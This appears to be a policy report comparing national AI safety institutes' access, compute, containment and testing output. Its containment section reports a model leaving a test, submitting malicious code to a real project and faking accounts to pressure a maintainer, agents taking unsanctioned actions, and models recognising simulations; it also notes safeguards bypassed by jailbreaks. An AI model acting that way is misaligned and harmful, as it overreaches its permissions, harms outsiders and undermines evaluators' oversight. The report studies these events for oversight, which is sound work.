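The British case shows that counting agreements can miss large differences in access. Of five models from September 2026 (Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), the institute tested Astra before release and did not get Mythos 5.1. Its coverage was one in five if the companies held back the other three, as the White House had asked, and four in five if they quietly shared them. The number of British agreements was the same in either case, and the same as in August.

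Nobody can fully record, for any institute today, how many days of model access it gets and how deep that access is, because this information is mostly confidential. A record with entries marked "unknown" is still more useful than a precise count of press releases. Institutes could publish annual totals, which would reveal little about any one developer.

### Skill and bargaining position

Access to models does not simply follow technical skill. Mythos 5.1 went to the US centre, which has roughly a seventh of the UK institute's technical staff. After that decision, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the UK institute has more overall capacity than the US centre.

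Most of the leading closed models come from American companies, and the US government can restrict their exports, buy their products or make business harder for them in other ways. Britain cannot get the same influence through skill in testing. It helps that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". That looks too strong after the October reversal, but he is right that Britain's access depends partly on Washington's discretion.

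September 2026 comes close to a natural experiment. A decision in another country sharply reduced the institute's expected access to new American models. The institute had the same people and tools at the end of the month as at the start, so its bargaining position must explain the drop.

An institute's skill also matters. Both companies named the institutes' mix of national security and machine learning expertise as a reason the work succeeded, and Anthropic describes a relationship that began with consultations and grew into testing at several stages of development. Some of this praise may be politeness, but companies don't usually give engineers' time to testers who find nothing. A plausible reading is that bargaining position largely decides whether an institute gets a model and how early, while skill has more effect on how deep the access becomes once the two sides have worked together.

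An analyst comparing capacity should count lost access as lost capacity whatever the cause, because an institute can't test a model it doesn't have. But a drop in access doesn't mean the testers got worse. Tests of open models help separate the testers' skill from their access, since any institute can get DeepSeek V4 without permission from Washington or Brussels. For closed models, the record should also name everyone who can stop the access, which means the developer and the US government for the American centre, and the developer and a foreign government for the British institute.

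## Compute and testing infrastructure

Besides a model and people to test it, an institute needs computers and a secure environment to run the tests in. The computing is relatively cheap. One full run of the UK institute's hacking tasks costs a few thousand dollars per model, and about $21,000 at most, but the cost rises steeply as testers let models work for longer. A shortage of secure enough test environments, not of chips, forced the UK institute to pause some of its tests in 2026.

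### What the computing power is for

To test a closed model, an institute sends instructions to servers that the developer controls and pays by the token, so it needs money more than hardware. The institute's own machines only have to run the agent software and any simulated network the model is attacking.

An open-weight model has to run on computers that the institute owns or rents. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte of memory. That is more than a single graphics chip holds, so testers have to link several chips to run it.

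Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, needs several times more memory than running it, because the computer stores extra numbers for every weight. Institutes use it partly to test how durable safeguards are. In October 2026, for example, AISI reported that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open protein models, but that fine-tuning could undo it. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, also needs the weights or special access, because researchers must record the model's internal activity.

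### Four kinds of compute

| Kind | Counted in | Best suited to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned hardware | chips | secret work, fine-tuning, interpretability | ages quickly and can't expand for a busy month |
| Time on a public supercomputer | chip-hours | large projects planned in advance | application rounds and project rules |
| Cash for cloud servers and tokens | money | urgent tests | price |
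| Free credits from a developer | tokens, or money at one company | that company's closed models | the company can stop them |

These resources can't be added up into one number because none of them can fully replace another. A million chip-hours on a supercomputer can't be used to run a model whose developer keeps the weights, and a developer's credits can't be used to fine-tune DeepSeek V4. Converting everything to money doesn't solve this, and help in kind is hard to value. A more useful record would list which kinds of test an institute could start this week and how large each could be.

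### What the institutes have

The best-documented resource is Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025. insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA 'Isambard-AI' Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) reports that it has more than 5,400 Nvidia superchips and forms part of a national AI Research Resource with Dawn, a machine in Cambridge. According to Computer Weekly, the AI minister named the UK institute among its future users in 2024. At least one project has followed, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, which lists work by Geodesic Research with the institute on whether science fiction can make AI misaligned.

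None of this shows how much of the machine the institute can use. The institute promises staff "substantial funding and computing resources" on its website but gives no amount. Running all year, 5,400 chips would supply about 47 million chip-hours, but crediting the institute with all of them would be as misleading as counting every employee of a host laboratory as its staff. For scale, a call for proposals from other users, reposted by Startup Networks, offers projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours over six or twelve months, but no funding. The larger allocation is about 3 per cent of a year's supply, or 160 chips running continuously for twelve months.

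Public supercomputers are also a poor fit for urgent work. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports that the science ministry decides who gets time on the machine, which may help an institute inside that ministry. But the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that demand has exceeded capacity in every call for access. A tester who gets a model two weeks before launch can't wait for the next call. Isambard-AI is probably more useful to the institute for long research projects than for testing new releases.

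Less is known about the US centre, whose budget for the cloud servers it rented for DeepSeek V4 is unclear. It is also unclear how much computing time South Korea's institute gets from its host, ETRI. A comparison table should have "unknown" for the British share, the American cloud budget and the totals for Japan, Canada, the EU, Singapore, South Korea, France, Australia and India. "Unknown" doesn't mean that these amounts are small or that governments are hiding them.

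### What one evaluation costs

The most an agent evaluation can cost in tokens is

C = N × k × T × p

where N is the number of tasks, k the number of attempts at each, T the token limit per attempt and p the average price of a token. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe a set of 71 hacking tasks at the UK institute, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens. That makes 355 attempts per model and up to 17.75 billion tokens.

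The token price comes from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. At the same 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If the most expensive attempt used all its tokens, the price was at most $1.20 per million. The price is low probably because most of the tokens are the model's own earlier work fed back in as input, for which developers charge less.

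| Token limit per attempt | Most tokens per model | Highest cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.775 billion | $2,130 |
| 50 million | 17.75 billion | $21,300 |
| 500 million | 177.5 billion | $213,000 |

The cost ceiling rises tenfold when the limit does. The actual cost should rise by less, because an attempt stops once it succeeds. At $10 an attempt, the runs in the middle row would actually cost about $3,550. Both cost figures come from a subset of the institute's tasks and from late-2025 models. A more expensive model would raise every entry in proportion.

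Even $21,300 for one model is only about a tenth of what NIST expects to pay for a new member of staff for a year. Testing costs matter more to a small institute that tests many models. Hacking tests alone, for twenty models a year at the 500-million limit, could cost up to $4.3 million, which is 43 per cent of the US centre's budget for 2026 and about 5 per cent of the UK institute's.

Testers can save some of this money. The UK institute has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops the others. The institute also describes cost per success, a measure by the security company Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. Cost per success falls at first as the token limit rises, then climbs once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit at which it is lowest is sensible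 for testing whether an attack would be worth an attacker's money, but may be too low for finding the most a model can do.

### How measured ability rises with the budget

On the UK institute's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token limit raises a model's success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. It gains 25 points from a 25-fold increase in tokens, or a little over 5 points per doubling. On the same curve, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, which would cost about $1,500 per attempt at the price above.

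The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared hacking and software tasks and found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones a government most wants to know about.

This affects the best models most. For models at the frontier in mid-2026, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the institute's suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026. The trend in time horizons over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. An institute that can only afford the lower limit would therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

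None of this holds for every subject. McFadyen and colleagues raised token limits well above the usual published ones and measured the average gain:

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
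| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tokens also matter on the two software benchmarks, where the gains were small because the usual limits are already high. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores there by about 25 per cent. On the hacking tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the scores at that limit are lower bounds on what the models can do.

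Elicitation also depends on whether the model gets feedback on its attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit answers repeatedly added 9 points when it got no feedback and 25 when testers told it whether each answer was right. A real attacker often gets this feedback automatically, because an attack on a computer either works or doesn't, but someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen may not find out for weeks whether it worked.

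Low-budget tests are still useful because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, their results help show what people with little money could do.

### Software and places to work

Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, has been free to use since spring 2024. It handles the instructions, tools and scoring that every evaluation needs. The institute's *Inspect Cyber* introduced an extension for hacking tests, because teams had often rewritten the same set-up code for each new benchmark. The US centre uses Inspect, and the UK institute has helped the centre and two non-profit testers, METR and Apollo Research, adopt the companion tools for isolated test environments.

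Shared software makes results easier to compare, but it also spreads mistakes. A poor default setting in Inspect could weaken scores in several countries at once, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. AISI notes that besides the software, researchers need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit their calls to developers' models, and computers to host models. A country can download Inspect in a few minutes, but it needs engineers to run this other infrastructure.

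Some tests need special facilities. Tests that use secret information need secure rooms and a classified network, and a closed model can only run on that network if its developer agrees to install it there. Testing whether a model helps a novice do practical biology requires a laboratory with safety staff. Few institutes would build one for occasional studies, so a signed agreement with a laboratory partner is part of an institute's capacity, which chip counts don't include.

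### Containment

A test environment also has to keep a dangerous model from doing harm. In July 2026 the UK institute set several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It left internet access on and turned off the developers' hacking filters to see what the models could do at their best. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but concludes that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

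According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's hacking tests gave models open internet access as standard, and it had not revisited that choice quickly enough as models improved. Without breaking out of containment, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs over about three days. AISI had no monitoring dedicated to the evaluation, but its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

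AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes several AISI teams working on this with the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute could not resume most of its testing until about the start of October. For about two months, the best-funded institute in this comparison could not run some of its most important tests, and more money or chips would not have immediately fixed the problem.

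Other institutes do not necessarily contain models better. Anthropic has described four incidents in tests by an outside partner, where a configuration error connected models to the open internet although their instructions said they had no access. An institute with no reported incidents may have excellent controls, but it may also test weaker models, set easier tasks or not read its logs. Better evidence would be a description of the institute's network controls, its live monitoring and its attempts to break its own defences. The UK institute has published some of this, including an embarrassing result from April 2026, when an agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member.

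Tighter containment can make a test less informative. Real attackers download tools, so a model without internet access may look weaker than it is. Simulating the internet avoids the danger of real access, but the newest models often notice the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July incident with simulated responses, but left GPT-6 Astra out of that analysis because it was too aware of the simulation for the results to be trusted. Building an environment that is both safe and convincing is becoming a specialist skill. Institutes that lack it will have to choose between tests that may understate a model's abilities and simulations that the model may recognise.

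### Credits from the companies being tested

A developer that gives an institute free tokens can lower its model's score by reducing the allowance, without refusing a test. Developers therefore have an incentive to give less: if one company's credits allow 50 million tokens an attempt and a rival's allow only 2.5 million, the rival's model looks safer. Free credits also give an institute one more reason to soften its findings, because the developer can cut the allowance.

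The usual reply is that institutes would otherwise do less testing. That is a good argument for a small institute, or for anyone who wants to run very long attempts on many models. It is much weaker for the standard hacking suite, which the US centre could run on twenty models, at the 50-million-token limit, for at most $426,000, or about 4 per cent of its 2026 budget. Buying those tokens would remove one source of pressure, but the centre would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

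Public supercomputers give institutes more independence, but only for work on open models. Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol supercomputing centre, argues in the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* that a country needs its own machines because companies have switched off access to commercial models abroad without warning.

If an institute accepts credits, it can limit the damage by fixing the amount before testing starts, using the same token limit for every developer's models, and paying for any shortfall itself. It should also publish the value of the credits so readers can see who paid for the test.

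## Testing output

By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the UK institute had tested more than 30 models. The two institutes count different things, and neither figure comes with a definition, so the totals are not directly comparable. Dividing them by technical staff gives about 2.7 evaluations per person in the United States and 0.3 models per person in Britain, but this almost certainly doesn't mean that the American testers are nine times as productive.

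### What the counts include

Institutes point to six main kinds of output.

| Output | Example | What a count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations completed | the US centre's "more than 40" | whether each took a day or a month |
| Models tested | the UK institute's "over 30" | how thorough the tests were, and whether they came before release |
| Reports published | the UK institute's report on AI trends | results that stayed confidential |
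| Tools released | the UK institute's Inspect | how much other testers rely on them |
| Flaws reported to developers | weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse | how serious each flaw was |
| Guidance and draft standards | the US centre's draft on measuring uplift | whether anybody follows it |

CAISI gave its figure of 40 evaluations on 5 May 2026, when it announced its newest access agreements. The figure seems to cover tests both before and after release, and it includes models that were still unreleased. If CAISI counts an early version, a final version and a separate safeguards test as three evaluations, the total could cover 13 or 14 models. If it counts one evaluation per model, it has tested more models than its British counterpart.

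In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, Narayan (2025) said the British institute had tested over 30 models from leading companies. Six months later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same figure, although the institute had by then tested at least one new model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The figure is therefore best read as a minimum that nobody had updated. If "over 30" meant between 31 and 39 on both dates, the institute tested between one and eight more models in those six months.

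The institute's count of tested models also seems to include old ones. Its published trends start with models from 2022, a year before the institute existed, so it must have tested those long after their release. Testing old models is a sensible way to draw a trend line, but a count that includes them is a poor measure of how many new models the institute can test in a year.

The number of model evaluations by Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the other institutes should appear in a comparison as "unknown".

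### Three reports and what they found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is the broadest British output. It combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards. Except where noted on a chart, staff ran each task ten times on each model.

For biology, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38 per cent. By 2025 the best models were about 60 per cent above that baseline, which implies a score of around 61 per cent. Because answering questions correctly doesn't show an ability to do the work, the institute also ran an uplift study. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet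 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would imply a success rate of about 34 per cent in the model group.

The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model's biological safeguards as to break those of a model released six months earlier. The institute does not name the models in most of its charts and keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret, so readers can follow the trend but can't check individual results.

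AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, answers a narrower question and names the models. Staff gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A technically minded non-expert could usually solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest need an expert. China's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a gap of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. The gap had been six to ten months in the institute's unpublished tests of models from 2025.

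Low token limits hold back the strongest models most, which is a reason to doubt this comparison of open and closed models. To check, AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the open models still matched the same closed models. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

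The US centre, CAISI, also tested GLM-5.2. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers nine capability benchmarks, the model's safeguards, and how easily an attacker could hijack it through planted emails or documents. Overall, the model performed like GPT-5.2 from December 2025, about six months behind. In hacking, it performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and the British testers found the same match using different tasks.

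The private benchmark, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, was probably the most informative of the nine. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.1 for Mythos Preview. On a well-known public programming test, the same models' scores were much closer, at 75.3, 87.1 and 89.6. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which looks much more plausible from the public test than from the private one. All five models in the report scored at least 95 per cent on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, so those three did almost nothing to separate the models, and the report contains less evidence than a count of nine benchmarks implies.

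### Guides, language tests and funded research

Other institutes do work that would not appear in a list of model evaluations. Japan's institute has written guides that companies can use to red-team their own systems and choose what to evaluate. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has run a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models, partly in their own languages. The Canadian institute's output will mostly be research papers by academics it funds. The South Korean institute's output is harder to attribute because it may publish some of its work under its host's name.

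Guides, language tests and grants can be more useful in an institute's own country than another hacking benchmark. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Malay or Korean, and a tester in London is badly placed to notice. But publishing a good guide to red teaming is weak evidence that an institute could test a new frontier model in two weeks. A comparison of capacity should count guides, language tests and grants separately and not add them together.

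### Why publication is a poor measure

For its first two years the British institute gave its results mainly to the government and AI companies, as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges. An analyst who judged it by its public reports in mid-2025 would have missed most of its testing. The US centre's public reports probably also leave out most of its testing. By early May 2026 it had published at least five reports on particular models or groups of models, including two with the British institute in 2024 and, later, two on DeepSeek's models and one on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Most of its 40 evaluations have no obvious public report.

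Counting publications also gives equal weight to very different outputs. AISI's blog has 41 posts from January to 26 October 2026, but only six name the tested models in their title or summary. Others introduce software, announce grants or describe a partnership with a voice-AI company. Some work appears several times. The Trends Report had a blog post on its main findings and then came first in the director's review of the year, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 is on both the British and American websites.

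An institute that knew others were ranking it by number of publications could easily raise its score by splitting one report into four. More seriously, it might choose quick tests of public models over slow, confidential work on unreleased ones, which is harder and usually more valuable to a government.

### The halt in American publication

In June 2026 the White House, citing national security, told the US centre to stop releasing reports on its tests of advanced models, according to Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026). A week earlier, an executive order had created the classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the newest testing agreements.

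The halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Both concern Chinese models, so the restriction may apply mainly to American ones, or officials may decide case by case. The centre also still issues guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft on uplift on 24 November. But earlier that month, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

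Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June. He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a large role, but asked the officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. On 4 August a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses frontier models and limits access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026).

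The most specific questions came on 13 August from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. He asked the commerce secretary to justify blocking the reports and to say whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. The administration's AI Action Plan had told the centre to research this and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", but recent reports leave the subject out. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, covers general capabilities, hacking, hijacking and safeguards. Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

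National security is a reasonable ground for withholding some results. A detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and a developer might share less if it expected its weaknesses to become public. But national security is a poor explanation for the missing propaganda results, because a finding that a Chinese model repeats the party line would not help an attacker. It also does not explain why hacking scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could be published. Officials may have a better explanation, but they have not given one publicly.

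Outsiders lost their main evidence of what the centre could do, but the centre did not necessarily test less. A team of about 17 people might even test more if it no longer had to prepare 21-page reports for the public.

Britain's AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. During the pause, in August and September, it published an incident report, a new software tool and a study of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations. The institute would have looked busy to anyone watching its website, even though part of its testing capacity was out of use.

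### Coverage

A better measure than the number of models tested is the share of new frontier models that the institute tested:

Coverage = frontier models tested ÷ frontier models released

Both numbers have to cover the same period. This measure differs from coverage by access, which counts the models an institute receives, because a small team may receive a model and have nobody free to test it.

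Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models in a year and an institute announces that it tested 18 models. If four of the 18 were older models that it tested again to extend a trend line, and two were small models well below the frontier, then it tested 12 of the 20 new frontier models.

| Models counted | Number | Share of the 20 released |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released that year and tested | 12 | 60% |
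| Those with results before release | 7 | 35% |
| Those with results before release on both hacking and biology | 4 | 20% |
| Those named in a public report | 3 | 15% |

Dividing the announced 18 by 20 would have given coverage of 90 per cent. Coverage also depends on which released models are counted. Including the smaller members of each model family might raise the number released to 30. The two small models the institute tested would then count too, and coverage would be 14 out of 30, or 47 per cent.

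The list of released models has to be compiled from sources other than test reports. The Chinese models in this section appear here because the US centre has published assessments of them, so a coverage figure of 100 per cent for those models would be meaningless. Coverage also gives every model equal weight. In the example, missing the year's most dangerous model lowers the score by five points, the same as missing one that hardly anybody uses, so the models an institute missed should be named next to the percentage.

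Outsiders can't currently compute coverage for closed models. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the British institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Public reports therefore give only a lower limit on coverage. In the example, that limit would be 15 per cent when actual coverage was 60 per cent.

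### Timeliness

A result is most useful when the developer can still act on it. If A is the day the institute gets the model, R the day it gives the developer a usable result and L the day of release, then

T = (R − A) ÷ (L − A)

A T below 1 means the result arrived in time. An institute that needs 15 days and gets the model 20 days before launch scores 0.75. With only 5 days' notice, the same team working at the same speed scores 3. T therefore depends on the testers' speed and on how early the developer provides the model, so a good record would give both numbers of days as well as the ratio.

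The dates for closed models are almost always confidential. For open models, outsiders can measure the time from release to publication, which is a rougher guide. The Kimi K3 assessment took seven days. The American report on GLM-5.2 has a cover date 22 days after the model's release, but it includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, nine days after the cover date. Either the centre published the report after 22 days and somebody later revised it, or the centre published it at least 31 days after the release. The British study of open models appeared about a month after GLM-5.2 and about three months after DeepSeek V4-Pro.

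These delays aren't directly comparable, because the Kimi K3 assessment was a preliminary look at hacking alone and the GLM-5.2 report covered much more. Testers can also brief ministers weeks before publication, and outsiders can't see when that happens.

### Depth

Depth is how much an evaluation could have found. An institute can record it in a grid, with areas of risk down the side and methods across the top. The Trends Report lists six areas (hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society) and six methods, which range from automatic question sets to red teaming and studies with human participants. For each model, the institute could mark the squares it filled and add the token limit it used. A percentage of filled squares would be misleading, because some combinations make little sense and a human study takes far more work than a question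 set.

Even a filled square needs a description of what was measured. The American report on GLM-5.2 includes biology, for instance, but the test measured only whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. A fluent but useless reply would score the same as a dangerous one. The test therefore measured the model's safeguards and not its ability to help make a weapon. Outsiders can already judge this for any published report that properly describes its methods.

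### Reproducibility

An evaluation is reproducible if a competent outside team could run it again and get about the same answer. The US centre's reports on open models do well by this standard. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks for GLM-5.2 are public, anyone can download the weights, and the centre describes its hardware, its settings and the compressed version of the model it used. Such details can affect scores, as GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics questions without a special instruction that Z.ai supplies for them.

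Two assessments of the same model can still give different scores on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent (±0.9) on a public test of writing software exploits in the centre's own report, and 24 per cent in the joint assessment with Britain. The 2.6-point difference is small and may come from different settings, but it is almost three times the stated margin.

Making tests reproducible conflicts with keeping them informative and safe. The private programming test was informative because Z.ai could not have trained its model on the tasks, and publishing them would let developers do so. Instructions for reproducing a test of weapons knowledge could be dangerous. A trusted second institute could repeat such tests confidentially, which would let governments check the results, though the public still could not.

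### Effect

Developers fix some of the flaws that institutes find, and governments probably care about these fixes more than any other testing output. Beaumont (2025) writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the British institute found dozens of vulnerabilities through its work on biological safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that developers had addressed "a large number" of the institute's findings before release, but did not give the number.

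Raw counts of flaws are nearly useless. Beaumont also mentions 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan. These are probably successful attacks, many of which may exploit the same weakness. But one of the "dozens" might be a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request.

A more useful measure is the share of serious flaws that stay fixed:

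Effect = fixes that hold when the institute tests again ÷ serious flaws reported

If an institute reports 12 serious flaws, the developer announces 9 fixes and 7 of those fixes survive a second attack, the effect is 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent. Counting the developer's announced fixes instead would give 75 per cent. An institute could also record how many hours an expert needs to break the safeguard before and after the fix. The 40-fold increase in the Trends Report is a measurement of this kind, but it compares two different models, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice.

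Both versions still count repairs the developer would have made without the institute. A developer could help by recording which flaws its own staff had found before the institute's report arrived. Outsiders can check a few cases that companies have described, such as the two weaknesses the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent, but they can't calculate what share of the flaws an institute reported were fixed, because the number reported is confidential.

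## Joint tests as a direct check on comparability

If two institutes test the same model on the same tasks without seeing each other's work, and their results agree within the margins of error, that is better evidence of comparable ability than equal budgets or staff. Matching results show that both institutes did the work, at least for that model and those tasks, and not just that they could pay for it.

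The institutes have come close to running such a check. The International Network, launched in November 2024, has published three joint testing exercises, but its members designed them to improve testing methods, not to compare one another. The gaps between institutes' scores were a main finding only in the first exercise.

### How laboratories check one another

Laboratories that make physical measurements faced this problem long before AI testing did. When a Japanese laboratory certifies the weight of a metal part, a buyer in Canada wants to know that a Canadian laboratory would have found the same weight. Laboratories check this with an interlaboratory comparison, in which several of them measure the same item, or samples of the same material, under conditions they agree in advance. If the organiser also judges each laboratory against criteria fixed beforehand, it is called a proficiency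 test.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, requires organisers of proficiency tests to check that the samples are alike and stay stable, and to guard against laboratories sharing results before they submit them. Under a 1999 arrangement, national measurement institutes, including NIST, accept one another's calibration certificates based partly on such comparisons between laboratories.

A common way to score two results is

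E = (a − b) / √(U_a² + U_b²)

Here a and b are the two results, and each U is twice the standard error of its result. If E lies between −1 and 1, the results agree. In a proficiency test, b is usually a trusted reference value instead of a second laboratory's result.

Suppose two institutes each give a model 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 36 at one and 48 at the other. The standard error of a success rate p over n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 4.8 and 5.0 percentage points. Doubling these gives U values of 9.6 and 10.0, so the size of E is 12/√(9.6² + 10.0²), or about 0.87, and the two results agree. With the same success rates on 400 tasks each, the margins halve, the size of E rises to about 1.73, and the results disagree.

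A small E can therefore mean either that both institutes tested well or that neither ran enough tasks to detect a difference. This is a practical problem because hacking benchmarks are often small. Cybench, a public set that several institutes have used, has 40 tasks. With one attempt per task and scores around 40 per cent, two institutes' scores would have to differ by about 22 points for E to exceed 1.

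The formula also treats the two results as independent, but when institutes share tasks they are not, because a hard task is hard for both. A paired, task-by-task comparison is therefore better. If b tasks succeed only at the first institute and c only at the second, the gap is (c − b)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)/n.

In the 100-task example, if the second institute's 48 successes include all 36 of the first's, then b is 0, c is 12 and the standard error is 3.2 points. The gap is 1.85 times its margin, a clear disagreement that the ordinary E score did not show. If only 16 tasks succeeded at both institutes, b is 20, c is 32, and the gap is 0.84 times its margin. The totals then agree, although outcomes differed on 52 of the 100 tasks. The institutes would want to know why before trusting either total.

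### The British and American tests of 2024

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both models are long out of date, but the tests show why institutes can work together without checking each other's work.

The American and British teams tested Claude's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. The American team attacked the safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, while the British team also used its own. Both teams regularly got past the safeguards, so the institutes agreed on the broad question of whether they could be bypassed.

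Their hacking results for o1 are harder to reconcile. According to their joint report, the American team used 40 public challenges, and o1 solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. At the difficulty level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the best comparison model.

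The difference in results doesn't show that either team made a mistake, because the tasks were different, the British figure covers one level of difficulty, and the American lead was four tasks. Using different tasks was probably the right choice, since it let the institutes test more widely in the short time before release. But it also meant nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the tasks and how much from the testers.

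### Llama in three institutes, 2024

The Network's first exercise used shared tasks. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with advice from other members. They used two platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and all three institutes produced results on two of the three benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores.

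| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, at first 89.9 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

An F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when an answer contains the right words and few others. The document does not define its margins, but 0.6 and 0.5 match one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 questions.

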